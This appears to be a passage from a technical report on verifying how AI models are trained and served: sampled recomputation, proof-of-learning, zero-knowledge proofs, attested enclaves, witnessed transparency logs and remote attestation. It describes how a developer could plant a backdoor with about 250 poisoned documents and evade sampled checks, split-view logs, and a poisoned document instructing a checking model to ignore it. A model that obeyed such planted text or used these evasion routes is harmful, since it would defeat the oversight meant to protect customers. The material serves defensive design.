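Repeating only part of the run needs less computation. The developer divides the run into 1,000 segments, saves the complete training state at the end of each, and gives the verifier the hashes of these states. The verifier picks some segments at random, loads the state at the start of each, repeats the training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved state.

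Suppose the developer altered 10 segments and the verifier checks 100. The chance that all 10 are among the 900 unchecked segments is:

```
900/1000 × 899/999 × ... × 891/991  =  0.347
```

The verifier therefore finds at least one altered segment with a probability of about 65%. Other cases compare as follows:

| Altered segments | 10 checked | 100 checked | 500 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
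| 10 | 9.6% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 40% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

A careful attacker would tamper with only one segment, as in the top row. IAPS cites experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the number needed did not seem to increase with model size. Each segment in the example covers 15 billion tokens, so 250 documents would fit in one. A developer who added them there would escape detection nine times out of ten, even if the verifier spent almost $900,000 checking 100 segments.

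The verifier should choose which segments to check only after the developer has committed to the saved states. Otherwise the developer could alter only the segments that won't be checked. In the example, each outside holder could commit to a secret number in advance, and the sum of the numbers could determine which segments are checked. Each segment must also start from the state in which the previous one ended, or the developer could swap the weights in between.

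The record must also end with the released weights, so the hashes of the last saved weights must match those of the weight files in the release manifest. Otherwise, a developer could complete an honest run, fine-tune the result on a few hundred documents without logging it, and ship the altered weights, and every segment of the record would still pass. Developers normally fine-tune their models, so the record has to include that stage. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the main run, so the verifier can repeat all of the fine-tuning and only a sample of the rest.

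Saving the states takes a lot of storage. Common training methods keep two running averages for every weight as well as the weight itself. At four bytes for each of these three numbers, one saved state of the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 840 GB, and a thousand take up 840 TB.

### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

Proof-of-learning (2021) was an early version of this idea. The trainer records its settings, the order of the data and a series of intermediate weights. The verifier repeats selected steps and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones.

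Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) exploited that tolerance in *OVIG*. Their simulated attacker pushed the training towards chosen answers while staying within the verifier's limits. This changed the model's answers to selected questions but barely changed its benchmark scores. Some of these attacks got past proof-of-learning even when the verifier could compare the weights after every step.

Su and colleagues propose a tighter test. They compare gradients, because the calculations that turn a gradient into a weight change can shrink the trace of an attack. They also look at the whole distribution of differences, since a single average can hide a large change to a few weights. To set limits on these differences, they ran honest training on ten types of GPU, measured how far the gradients differed, and tripled the result. No attack in their tests passed, even with 2,000 steps between saved states.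 When reused on a different dataset, the limits wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments.

The method suits a company that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model. A committee repeats parts of the work, and the contractor loses a deposit if the work fails this check. Su and colleagues assume that most committee members are honest and that the contractor wants to maximise its profit. But a developer that a government has threatened with prosecution may be willing to lose the deposit. The committee also has to see the training data, and the method does not cover attacks on the running averages stored in each saved state.

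### Proof-of-training-data

Proof-of-training-data, from 2023, avoids repeating the training steps. A language model predicts text better just after training on it than it does later. The verifier therefore tests whether each saved state is unusually good at predicting the data that the developer declares for the segment of training just before it.

This test can expose a developer that did not train on the data it declared. But if the model also learned some undeclared text, the test result will look normal. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) confirmed that the method does not reliably detect added data. This is a serious weakness because a developer trying to plant a secret loyalty would probably add data and leave the declared data unchanged.

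### Making repeats match exactly

If every honest repeat of the training produced exactly the same weights, the verifier would not need to allow for small differences. The developer can get close to this by fixing the type and number of chips, the software version and the order of every addition. Training then runs more slowly, because the fastest GPU programs add numbers in whatever order is quickest. The verifier also needs the same hardware, which may be hard to rent two years later.

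Other techniques aim for identical results on different chips. One is to calculate in higher precision than necessary and then round. The two sums above, for example, both round to 0.6. When a result falls almost exactly halfway between two rounded values, a tiny difference can change which way it rounds, so the trainer logs the direction and the verifier rounds the same way. Su and colleagues report that their own method added 14.3% more computation, while a deterministic method of replay added 4.75 times as much as theirs, which works out to about 68%. The deterministic method also needed over a thousand times as much storage.

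When a training run can be repeated exactly, refereed recomputation can settle disputes about its result. Two organisations each carry out the whole run and record the hash of every saved state. If their final hashes differ, a referee finds the first disagreement by comparing their hashes at the middle of the run, then at the middle of whichever half contains it, and so on. Ten comparisons are enough to find it among 1,000 segments. The same search within that segment leads to a single step, which the referee repeats to see which organisation was right.

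*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that this method needs only one honest participant. However, someone has to pay for the second run. Two organisations under the same government might also both follow an order to train on the same altered data, leaving the referee no disagreement to examine.

### Recording every step as it happens

Liu and Sharma's method checks the training run as it happens. A recorder program runs alongside the training program. At every step, it records a fingerprint of the weights before and after, together with a hash of the data, and signs the entry. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or replace an entry without breaking the chain. The recorder then repeats the step with a probability of about 1%. The trainer cannot predict which steps will be repeated, because the choice depends on results already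 recorded. The recorder repeats the step immediately and on the same hardware, which avoids differences between chips and the need to store a thousand saved states.

In tests, the method detected almost every attack that earlier research suggests is large enough to poison a model. But the altered data in those tests was spread evenly over the training run. An attacker who altered a single step would have a 99% chance of escaping detection, and the chance of detection reaches 95% only at about 300 altered steps. Concentrating the altered data in a few steps may make it less effective, since later training can partly overwrite it, but a developer could put those steps near the end of the run.

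The greater weakness is that the recorder runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour, copy its code or alter it unnoticed. They scrambled the program to make these attacks difficult, but a large developer with skilled engineers and several months might well succeed. The recorder would be safer in hardware that the outside holders supply and inspect.

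### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. For training, the developer publishes commitments to its data and weights, and proves that the declared procedure produces those weights from that data. The verifier does not have to repeat the training or trust the developer's hardware.

Early proofs of training worked only for small models. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first such proof for deep learning. The 2024 system Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition model, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

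It is now possible to prove how a language model was trained, but only for short runs. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves one fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step takes. The step trains only an adapter and leaves the rest of the model fixed. If the same factor applied to the main run in the example, the proof would take 50 years on the 10,000 chips. Full training would probably be harder to prove than adapter training.

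There are two main reasons for this. First, the proof has to cover every intermediate number. A single step for a 7-billion-parameter model goes through 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, one layer at a time. Second, proofs work with whole numbers, whereas the fastest GPU circuits are built for low-precision arithmetic. The developer has to convert the model to whole numbers first, and would have to release the weights from that version of the training for the proof to apply to them.

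Proofs could still be useful for the last stage, fine-tuning. At four minutes a step, a 1,000-step fine-tune would take about three days to prove on one GPU. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that are tied to a declared dataset, keep the individual examples hidden, and take only 17 to 31 seconds per step. Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model used in that test.

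Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training by having the developer prove how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the final weights, an auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves the model's performance on it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts of the calculation that they measured took 131 seconds. The amount of computation does not depend on the length of the training run, but the proof contains no information about how the developer trained the model. It also won't reveal a backdoor unless the auditor's text happens to include the trigger.

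### Signed records from secure hardware

A developer can also sign a description of the training without proving it. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, drafted a format for this, which is one author's proposal and not a standard. One signed entry contains a root hash of the training documents, and the entry for the weights refers back to it. A version for the example, with invented hashes, might contain:

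```
training record     example-70b, release 3
training data       15 billion documents, root hash 5e90...c3d8
training program    82ab...017f
seed and settings   f46c...9be2
saved states        1,000, root hash 0d17...a85b
released weights    as in manifest c41f...9a07
```

If the developer signs this record with its own key, a verifier has only the developer's word that it is accurate. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that adds evidence from hardware by running the training program in a secure enclave, much as in an attested build. The enclave signs a record of what the program did and the hash of every input and output file. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning and training to the data.

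Atlas takes little extra computation because nobody repeats the training. But its prototype protects the main processor, and large models are trained mostly on GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues expect newer GPUs with protected modes to help. They exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their threat model, though a developer could carry out such attacks in its own data centre.

### The largest tests by late 2026

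| Method | Largest model in the tests | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record of every step, 1% repeated (Liu and Sharma) | Training of a model with 2.02 billion parameters, measured over 100 million tokens | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Repeats with a tolerance (Su and colleagues) | Fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model, with up to about a billion weights free to change | 14.3% more computation |
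| Zero-knowledge proofs of single steps (listed by Xia and colleagues) | Adapter for a 13-billion-parameter model | About 1,000 times the cost of the step |
| Signed records from an enclave (Spoczynski and colleagues) | Fine-tuning of models based on others with about 2 billion parameters | Under 8% more training time |

Liu and Sharma's test seems to be among the largest for training a whole language model, and they call their system the first to work above a billion parameters with practical overhead. By the six-operations rule, the test covered about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations on two GPUs, roughly five million times fewer than the example's training run. The overhead may differ on 10,000 chips, where machines fail during training and engineers restart from earlier states. There seems to be no published case of outsiders verifying the complete training of a leading commercial model.

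### Harmful data in an honest record

Even a perfect record shows only that the developer trained the model on certain data. If those data include 250 documents that teach a backdoor, every repeat of the training will still match the record. A developer under pressure may prefer recording these documents to hiding them, because it then has nothing to falsify. Someone therefore has to inspect the data for such documents.

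People cannot do this by reading a sample. At 1,000 tokens per document, the example has 15 billion documents. A reviewer who spent a minute on each of a million random documents would need more than eight working years and have a 1.7% chance of seeing any of the 250.

Software can search all of the training data. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought calls a rough research note, recommends that companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way. They could then filter out poisoned documents before training and use the saved data to guide tests of the finished model. In January, Forethought suspected that leading companies did not yet track data this way or reliably prevent someone from swapping a model after it has been tested.

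Filters can fail against an attacker who knows how they work, so Forethought suggests keeping the details from most employees. That does little if the developer itself is under pressure, so the outside holders in the example should run their own filter and keep its details from the developer.

Some poisoned data may also look harmless to anyone who reads it. Forethought describes an attacker who copies a model partway through training and fine-tunes the copy to be secretly loyal. The attacker then compares the two sets of weights and searches for ordinary-looking text that would push the original in the same direction. Forethought presents this as a question for experiments and does not claim that it works. As a precaution, it suggests that developers add data created during the run only if they have tracked and vetted its origin. An attacker needs access to the partly trained model to choose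 such text, so completing the list of training data before training starts would make the attack harder.

Inspecting the data in this way leaves some risk, which is one reason to test the finished model's behaviour as well.

### Confidentiality and who could do the checking

The main practical objection is that developers do not want to show anyone their training data. How they choose and prepare it is a valuable trade secret, some documents contain personal information, and the data may be evidence in court. Sharif puts the damages at stake in pending copyright lawsuits over training data at more than $4 billion as of March 2026.

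Even a partial record can reveal some of what is in the training data. Liu and Sharma's record lets people check whether a particular text was included without seeing the rest. This would help a signer look for a known poisoned document, but a publisher could also use it to look for its books.

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data and weights, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier can still see the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too. A system called ZkAudit could help with data inspection. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first proves that its committed weights came from its committed data. Auditors can later request a calculation on either, such as a count of documents that mention a certain person, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct, without access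 to the files.

An AI system could also read the data and report only its conclusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated that this was one to four years away. It warned that a model capable of the task might not be trustworthy, and that such models need better protection against text written to manipulate them. For example, a poisoned document could include text telling the checking model to ignore that document. The checking model also should not come from the developer whose data it inspects.

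Spoczynski and colleagues suggest that users, vendors or regulators could verify training records. Most users lack the computing power to repeat any of the training. A government agency might have the chips and the legal right to see the data, but it may answer to the same government that is pressing the developer. A competitor has the skills to do the check, but also an interest in learning the developer's secrets.

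In the example, the outside holders jointly hire a specialist firm from a country other than the developer's. Its engineers work in a closed room on the developer's premises, using machines they brought and set up themselves. They can see the data and the saved states but take away only a report of which checks passed. A separate team from the firm runs the data filter, so no single employee sees both the data and the full training method.

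Repeating 100 segments on 1,000 chips takes 18 days, so the engineers cannot wait until the run is over, but they can start while the developer is still training. Each time the developer commits to the end of a segment, the holders' random numbers are used to decide whether to check it, with a one in ten chance that it is checked. The developer never knows in advance which segments the engineers will repeat, and the chance of catching at least one of 10 altered segments is still 65%. The engineers also repeat all the fine-tuning.

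Much of this cost arises only when the developer trains a new base model. If a later release is another fine-tune of the same base model, the engineers check only the new fine-tuning stage. If the developer's government bars the engineers from the building, the holders will get no report, and their contract lets them refuse to sign.

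## Publishing every release in a public log

In the example so far, the developer and three of the five holders could sign an altered model for a single ministry, and the ministry's verifier would accept it. The other two holders and the other customers might never learn that the altered model existed.

A transparency log removes this secrecy. The website transparency.dev, which is for people who build such logs, defines one as an append-only, globally consistent list of entries. The developer enters the hash of every manifest, and each customer's verifier refuses any model whose manifest is not in the log. To ship the altered model, the developer would therefore have to put the hash of its manifest where anyone can see it. The weights stay private because the log contains only hashes and short descriptions.

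### A log with four entries

Some logs have tens of millions of entries, so it can be impractical for customers to check a log by downloading all of it. Most logs therefore use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, remains. Sentry does much the same with blocks of weights.

In this toy version, each release has a two-digit hash. To combine two hashes, the software adds 3 times the left one to 7 times the right one and keeps the last two digits:

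```
releases 1 to 4:    12    45    83    27

left pair:     3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which counts as 51
right pair:    3 × 83 + 7 × 27 = 438, which counts as 38
root:          3 × 51 + 7 × 38 = 419, which counts as 19
```

The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement is the tree head.

An inclusion proof shows that a release is in the log. A customer who receives release 3 computes its hash, 83. The operator supplies 27, the hash next to it, and 51, the result for the other pair. The verifier combines 83 with 27 to get 38, then 51 with 38 to get 19, which matches the signed root. An altered file with the hash 84 would produce a root of 40 instead.

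Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with 2²⁰ entries, just over a million, the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The developer can send the proof along with 140 GB of weights, so the customer's machine doesn't have to contact the log.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the log had three entries when the customer last saw it. Release 3 had no neighbour then, so the root combined 51 with 83, which gives 734 and counts as 34. The operator now sends 51, 83 and 27. The verifier rebuilds the old root from 51 and 83, then uses all three numbers to rebuild the new root, 19. Both calculations use the same 51 and 83, so the first three entries have not changed. If the operator had altered release 2 from 45 to 46, the left pair would give 58, and 58 with 83 gives 55 instead of 34. With two-digit hashes,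 a dishonest operator could find other numbers that fit by trial and error, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with real hashes.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can pass both tests by keeping two versions of the log. Everyone else sees release 4 with the hash 27, while the ministry sees an altered model with the hash 64 in the same place:

```
right pair:    3 × 83 + 7 × 64 = 697, which counts as 97
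root:          3 × 51 + 7 × 97 = 832, which counts as 32
```

The ministry gets a valid inclusion proof for the altered model, and it gets a valid consistency proof because both versions of the log begin with the same three releases. This is called a split view, and the only sign is that the ministry's root is 32 while everyone else's is 19. A pressured developer that ran its own log could easily do this, and a government could order an outside operator to do it.

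Customers can look for split views by comparing tree heads, a practice known as gossip. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* lets users of the programming language Go upload the latest tree head their machine has received, and compares that tree head with its own. As of 15 February 2026, it had verified all 50,138,204 entries in Go's log.

In *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (2016), written during Apple's dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone, the computer scientist Bryan Ford explained why gossip is not enough against a government. He pointed out that a device compares tree heads only after it has accepted an update, and that an altered update can switch the comparison off. An attacker who controls the device's internet connection can also block the comparison. A ministry that runs its model on an isolated network would have a similar problem, since its machines could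 not contact anyone to compare tree heads.

### Signatures from witnesses

Ford's solution is to have outsiders, called witnesses, check each tree head before the customer accepts it. Each witness remembers the last tree head it signed and signs a newer one only if it comes with a valid consistency proof. A witness that has signed root 19 will refuse to sign root 32 for a log of the same length. The verifier accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

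Suppose there are seven witnesses, of whom up to two are dishonest. Three signatures guarantee that at least one honest witness has seen the tree head. A split view is still possible, because the two dishonest witnesses could sign both versions and a different honest witness could sign each. If the verifier requires five signatures, any two groups of five share at least three witnesses, at least one of whom is honest and would refuse to sign both versions. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) takes the general rule from research on unreliable networks: 2f + 1 signatures out of 3f + 1 witnesses protect against f dishonest ones.

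Unlike a key holder, a witness doesn't judge the release, so a server can do the job automatically in seconds. If each of the seven servers is online 99% of the time, independently of the others, at least five are available 99.997% of the time. Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses could also check that each version number belongs to only one file, or even rebuild the software. For slow checks, they propose two signatures, one confirming that the witness has seen the statement and the other that it has completed the check.

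Syta and colleagues designed their protocol, CoSi, to work with thousands of witnesses, so that nobody could realistically coerce enough of them. Separate 64-byte signatures from 8,192 witnesses would take up half a megabyte, so CoSi combines them into one. The exchange of commitments, challenge and signature shares is much the same as in FROST, but the leader, who wants the statement signed, arranges the witnesses in a branching tree. Each witness combines its own commitment, and later its own share, with those from the branches below and passes the result up, so the leader handles only a few messages.

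Unlike in FROST, each witness has its own complete key, and the signature records which witnesses were missing. A verifier can therefore require, for example, enough witnesses from each of several regions. The signature is usually under 100 bytes, and about 1,100 bytes at worst with 8,192 witnesses.

In the experiment, 32 machines in a test laboratory ran up to 33,825 witness programs, with an artificial delay of 200 milliseconds for each round trip between any two. With 8,192 witnesses, signing with CoSi took just over two seconds on average and always under three. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, and a form of threshold signing became impractical beyond about 32. Adding CoSi to an existing log server for website certificates took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's time.

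These results suggest that computing and network delays are not the obstacle. But one team ran all the programs, so the experiment could not show whether thousands of independent organisations would agree to take part. Membership cannot be open to everyone, because an attacker could then join under thousands of names. Seven witnesses are enough for the example, and their separate signatures total 448 bytes.

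Syta and colleagues also suggest a way for a manufacturer to keep shipping updates if its witnesses fail or try to extort money: devices could require many witnesses for automatic updates, but few or none for updates the user starts by hand. That exception would be dangerous in the example, because a pressured developer could phone the ministry and talk an administrator through a manual installation. Listing the witnesses in the root file is safer, because replacing them then takes four root signatures and the 30-day wait.

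### CHAINIAC

A witnessed log can show that a release is public, but not that anyone has approved or rebuilt it. Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017), in *CHAINIAC*, combined all three protections in one system for ordinary software:

1. Developers review the source code, and a set number of them sign a hash that covers both the source and the finished programs.
2. The witnesses check these signatures and confirm that the release follows the previous one in the log.
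3. Some of the witnesses also compile the source and compare the result with the finished programs.
4. The witnesses sign the release together and add it to the log.
5. The user's machine checks their joint signature before installing anything.

An attacker who coerces enough developers still has to submit the altered release to the witnesses, and so has to publish it. A company that wants to keep its source code secret can share the code only with the witnesses who rebuild the release, under a confidentiality agreement.

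CHAINIAC's log also lets a machine that has been switched off for a long time catch up without checking every release it missed. Witnesses sign links from older entries to newer ones, and some of these links skip many entries. When Nikitin and colleagues replayed 30 days of requests to the main Python package repository, following these links used about a fifth of the data that checking every update would have needed. The witnesses also sign a statement of the latest version at least once an hour, so customers can notice if someone is withholding an urgent fix.

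| Task | Cost in the tests |
|---|---|
| Checking, rebuilding and signing one Debian package | About 5 minutes on average for each witness |
| Signing a list of about 52,000 packages | About 20 seconds of processor time for each witness |
| Downloading the latest list to a user's machine | 16% more data than without CHAINIAC |

The first figure is partly an estimate, because Nikitin and colleagues measured the build time on four machines and assumed it would be the same in groups of up to 127. In a separate test, 20 of 127 packages did not match the hashes Debian had published, and the witnesses would have had to refuse them in a real deployment. Debian's builds have become more reproducible since then.

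CHAINIAC's method suits an AI model's serving code, but witnesses cannot rebuild the weights in five minutes. The example therefore relies on the outside holders and the specialist firm to check the training, and uses the witnesses only for the log.

### Logs in use in 2026

Several public logs work on a large scale, but they differ in who does the checking.

| Log | What it records | Who checks it |
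|---|---|---|
| Go checksum database | Hashes of public Go packages | Go's own tool, automatically |
| Rekor | Signatures made with Sigstore, including some on AI models | The recipient's verifier, if the recipient runs one |
| Google's log for Pixel phones | Fingerprints of official system software | The phone's owner, with a separate tool |

The Go database is the best model for the example because the recipient's own software does the checking. Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, designed it for cases where a programmer has no earlier hash to compare with, because they are using a package for the first time or upgrading it. Go's tool then automatically looks up the hash in the database.

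Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* (2025) announced a redesign of Rekor that costs less to run and periodically starts a new log. Adding an entry takes a few seconds because the new version handles requests in batches. Sigstore also promised built-in witnessing, which its release notes list in an update the following month (Sigstore). However, Sigstore has since decided to keep the old version as the default for the foreseeable future, because the new one would break some existing software and the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures will do so again. Developers can choose the new version, but those who accept the default apparently do not get built-in witnessing.

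Google's log for its Pixel phones covers firmware and the rest of the system software. In the version Google introduced, the phone does not check the log before it starts. Its owner has to read a fingerprint from the phone and look it up with a tool on a computer. This can reveal an altered system after someone has installed it, but does not prevent the installation.

Public witnesses are at an earlier stage. Google runs witnesses for development and staging, the last round of testing before real use, but was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes much the same position at a smaller operator. Geomys, which maintains open-source software, also runs a staging witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness will probably encounter bugs and has no engineer on call. All three operators use shared lists from the Witness Network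 project, so a new log can reach several witnesses with one application. The developer in the example could use these services for a trial, but would need contracts with seven production witnesses before customers relied on the log.

### Flaws in the checking software

The mathematics of these logs is sound, but the programs that check the proofs have had serious flaws. Go (2026) announced in August that a malicious server could forge parts of the tree and make Go's tool accept an altered package that was not in the log. An earlier flaw let such a server send an empty answer, or one about a different package, and the tool could continue as if the check had succeeded. Go has fixed both flaws.

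Sigstore's tools had similar problems. Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703 Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* reports that Cosign could accept a file with an unrelated log entry. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a tool that can require entries in several logs but did not check that the entries came from different logs, so one compromised log could meet the requirement alone.

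Updates have fixed all four flaws, but customers should still test that the verifier rejects an empty proof, a valid proof for another model, and several signatures from the same witness.

### Logs of AI models

There seems to be no public case in which customers' machines reject a leading developer's model unless its release is in a witnessed log. IBM's Granite signatures appear in Rekor, but checking them is optional unless an operator installs something like Red Hat's add-on. The nearest example from a large company is probably Apple's log of the software on its AI servers, which Apple's devices check before sending a request.

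Some of the software for an enforced log already exists. Sigsum, an open-source project, designed its logs so that a user's machine can reject anything unlogged without making extra network connections. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a project that records its signatures in the new version of Rekor so that nobody can make a signature and then hide it. There seem to be no developers willing to ship a verifier that rejects their own unlogged models, and no customers demanding one.

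### Who reads the entries

A log exposes an altered model only if someone reads it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) recommends that software maintainers monitor logs for new entries under their own names, so that they quickly learn of a stolen key. This works against criminals, but a developer that has made an entry under orders will not report it. In the example, the escrow agent therefore compares every entry with its deposits, and an association of customers runs a second monitor in another country.

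They also need time to react. If a ministry can install a model as soon as its hash is in the log, the model may cause damage before anyone reads the entry. The example's verifier therefore waits 24 hours after the witnesses sign. The developer can enter a manifest in the log when it sends it to the key holders, so the wait overlaps with their two working days. Fallbacks that the holders signed in advance are already in the log and can go live immediately.

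A bare hash would tell these readers that a new release exists, but nothing about what it does. The entry should therefore also describe the change, as in this invented case:

```
entry               4
model               example-70b, release 4
manifest            b83e...51c9
previous manifest   c41f...9a07
changed files       all 28 weight files, system prompt
stated change       fine-tuned on 2 million new documents
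intended for        all customers
deposited with      both escrow agents
```

The witnesses cannot tell whether the description is true, but a false one leaves public evidence against the developer. The escrow agent can compare the description with the deposited files.

Custom models make an altered release harder to spot in the log. A developer that sells separate adapters to thousands of companies will fill the log with entries for single customers, and the entry for a ministry's altered adapter would look like the rest. Each of these entries should carry a code that the customer recognises, so that the ministry can notice a release it did not order. The code doesn't help if the ministry ordered a new adapter and received an altered one.

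### Changes that a log leaves hidden

Ford acknowledged that witnesses may be unable to recognise a backdoor, especially if they see only the finished program. But they can notice that a company has signed two different files with the same version number, or a version that hardly anyone has received. Security researchers can then examine the differences. He also pointed out that a company, or a malicious employee, could put a subtle flaw into the release that everyone runs, and that such flaws can go unnoticed for years.

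If a government ordered the developer to alter every copy, the change would appear in the log as an ordinary release. The developer would enter one manifest, all customers would receive the same files, and the witnesses would have no reason to object. Altering every copy would still expose the altered model to far more people than a targeted release would, which may deter a government that wants secrecy.

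Finding the flaw is also harder in a model than in a program, because comparing two sets of weights does not show the purpose of a change. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can at least test both versions. Otherwise, only the holders, the escrow agent and the customers who have the files can do so.

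## Proving which model a hosted service is running

A ministry that uses the hosted version of the 140 GB model receives only text, so its verifier has nothing to hash. The developer could send the ministry's questions to an altered model, or add a paragraph to the system prompt for that one account. The public log would still contain the correctly signed manifest of release 3, but the manifest would describe a model the ministry was not using.

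There are two ways to find out which model produced an answer. A chip in the server can sign a report of the software the server has loaded, a method Apple's phones and computers already use. Alternatively, someone with a trusted copy of the model can check whether the answer is consistent with that copy.

### How a server reports what it has loaded

Remote attestation begins when the server starts. A security chip contains a register, a small memory that programs can add to but not overwrite until the next restart. Each program in the start-up sequence hashes the next one, adds that hash to the register, and then starts that program. With the toy hash from the four-entry log, the register's new value is the last two digits of 3 times its old value plus 7 times the new hash.

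```
firmware, hash 31:              3 × 0  + 7 × 31 = 217, which counts as 17
operating system, hash 58:      3 × 17 + 7 × 58 = 457, which counts as 57
serving program, hash 24:       3 × 57 + 7 × 24 = 339, which counts as 39
weights and prompt, hash 44:    3 × 39 + 7 × 44 = 425, which counts as 25
```

Adding a sentence to the system prompt might change the last hash from 44 to 45, and the register would then end at 32 instead of 25. With real hashes, no later program can change it back.

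The user's device then checks the server before sending it anything. Designs differ in detail, but a typical exchange goes like this:

1. The device sends the server a fresh random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old report.
2. The server's protected software generates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one in protected memory.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the register's value, the random number and the public key.
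4. The device checks the chip's signature against a certificate from the chip's maker, and compares the register's value with a published one.
5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the request with the public key from the report. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The last step stops the operator from having the device check an unmodified machine and then passing the request to another machine, because the other machine cannot decrypt it. Google Cloud offers its customers software that sets up connections of this kind, but customers have to use it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes systems whose hardware offers protection but whose users never verify it, so nothing stops sensitive data from being sent to a compromised server.

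Large models run on GPUs, so the evidence has to cover those too. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* describes a design in which a verifier checks evidence about the main processor, the GPU, the software and its settings. A separate service then releases the key that decrypts the weights. This arrangement, a form of confidential computing, can keep a data centre's owner from copying a developer's model. The user learns nothing from it unless the user's device also receives the evidence and can compare it with a value that someone other than the developer has checked.

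### What Apple's devices refuse

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Its main purpose is to keep users' data private from everyone, including Apple's staff, but the same design also limits what Apple can run in secret.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can load more while it is running. Apple publishes "the measurements of all code" in an append-only log. The user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose reported measurements match a release in the log, so iPhones would send nothing to a server that Apple started with an unlogged program.

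Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders download the programs in each release, start a release on a Mac and check that the log is consistent. Apple has also published the source code of some components, though the licence to use it lasts 90 days, according to a comment reproduced on Michael Tsai's blog (2024).

Apple promises to publish each program within 90 days of its entry in the log, or when relevant updates are available if that is sooner. A new release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before researchers see more than its hash. In the example, by contrast, the escrow agent has every file before customers do.

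The other gap is that nobody outside Apple can rebuild the programs from source. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, examined how Apple's devices use the service and found one case in which the servers did not behave as the published source suggested. The source checks the signature on a user's credential, but the servers accepted credentials whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros, so the check seemed to be switched off. This flaw affected access to the service and not the model's answers, but it shows that reading source code isn't enough to establish what a server does if a setting elsewhere decides which parts of the code run.

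### Making one user hard to single out

PCC also addresses targeted releases. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and a blind-signed credential proves that the user is authorized without revealing who they are. The program that distributes requests among servers therefore cannot identify the user. Each device also encrypts its request for only a few servers, so one compromised server can read only a small share of the traffic.

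Suppose Apple logged an altered release and ran it on 1% of its servers. Apple could not steer a particular minister's questions to those servers, so the altered release would answer about 1% of everyone's questions. Researchers would have a fair chance of encountering it, and the log would contain its hash.

The protection covers routing but not the content of the question, so every server could still run a model with a backdoor that the ministry's name triggers.

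### Whether the measurements cover the model

It is much less clear that PCC lets outsiders establish which weights produced an answer. Apple says code and "model assets" have the same integrity protection on the server, which should stop an intruder from altering the weights. But Apple has committed to publishing the operating system, applications and other executable programs, and does not mention weights. Researchers who run a release on their own Mac get "demonstration models".

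The device sends the system prompt with each request, along with the names of the requested model, adapter and tokenizer, so at least some of the instructions come from software on the user's side. A name such as "instruct_server_v1.base", which Dittmar and colleagues found, does not identify a particular set of weights, because Apple could give new weights the old name. According to a copy on ConductAtlas of the contents list of Apple's security guide, PCC also has settings that Apple can update while a server is running, and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage the server's behavior. An outsider would need to know whether any weights, adapters or instructions arrive that way, and whether the measurement in the log changes when they do.

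Dittmar and colleagues tested the model from December 2025 to early March 2026. They repeated selected questions to check whether it had changed during that time, and the answers matched. A published hash of the weights in the server's report would have been a more direct check.

Hashing the weights as part of attestation is technically feasible. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private AI hosting, illustrates its method with a 140 GB model. It splits the weights into about 34 million blocks of 4 KB, builds a Merkle tree over them and puts the 32-byte root into the attestation. The server can then check each block in 26 steps as it reads it, which avoids a long wait before the first answer. This is the vendor's own description, and the check covers the weights as they are read from disk.

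A verified hash can also connect a model to its test results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a scheme in which an auditor tests the model inside protected hardware, then publishes the result in a log with a statement from the hardware identifying which model was tested. A user can then send questions to the same model on another protected server. If the developer serves a quantised version, another statement links it to the original.

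### Running the service on someone else's hardware

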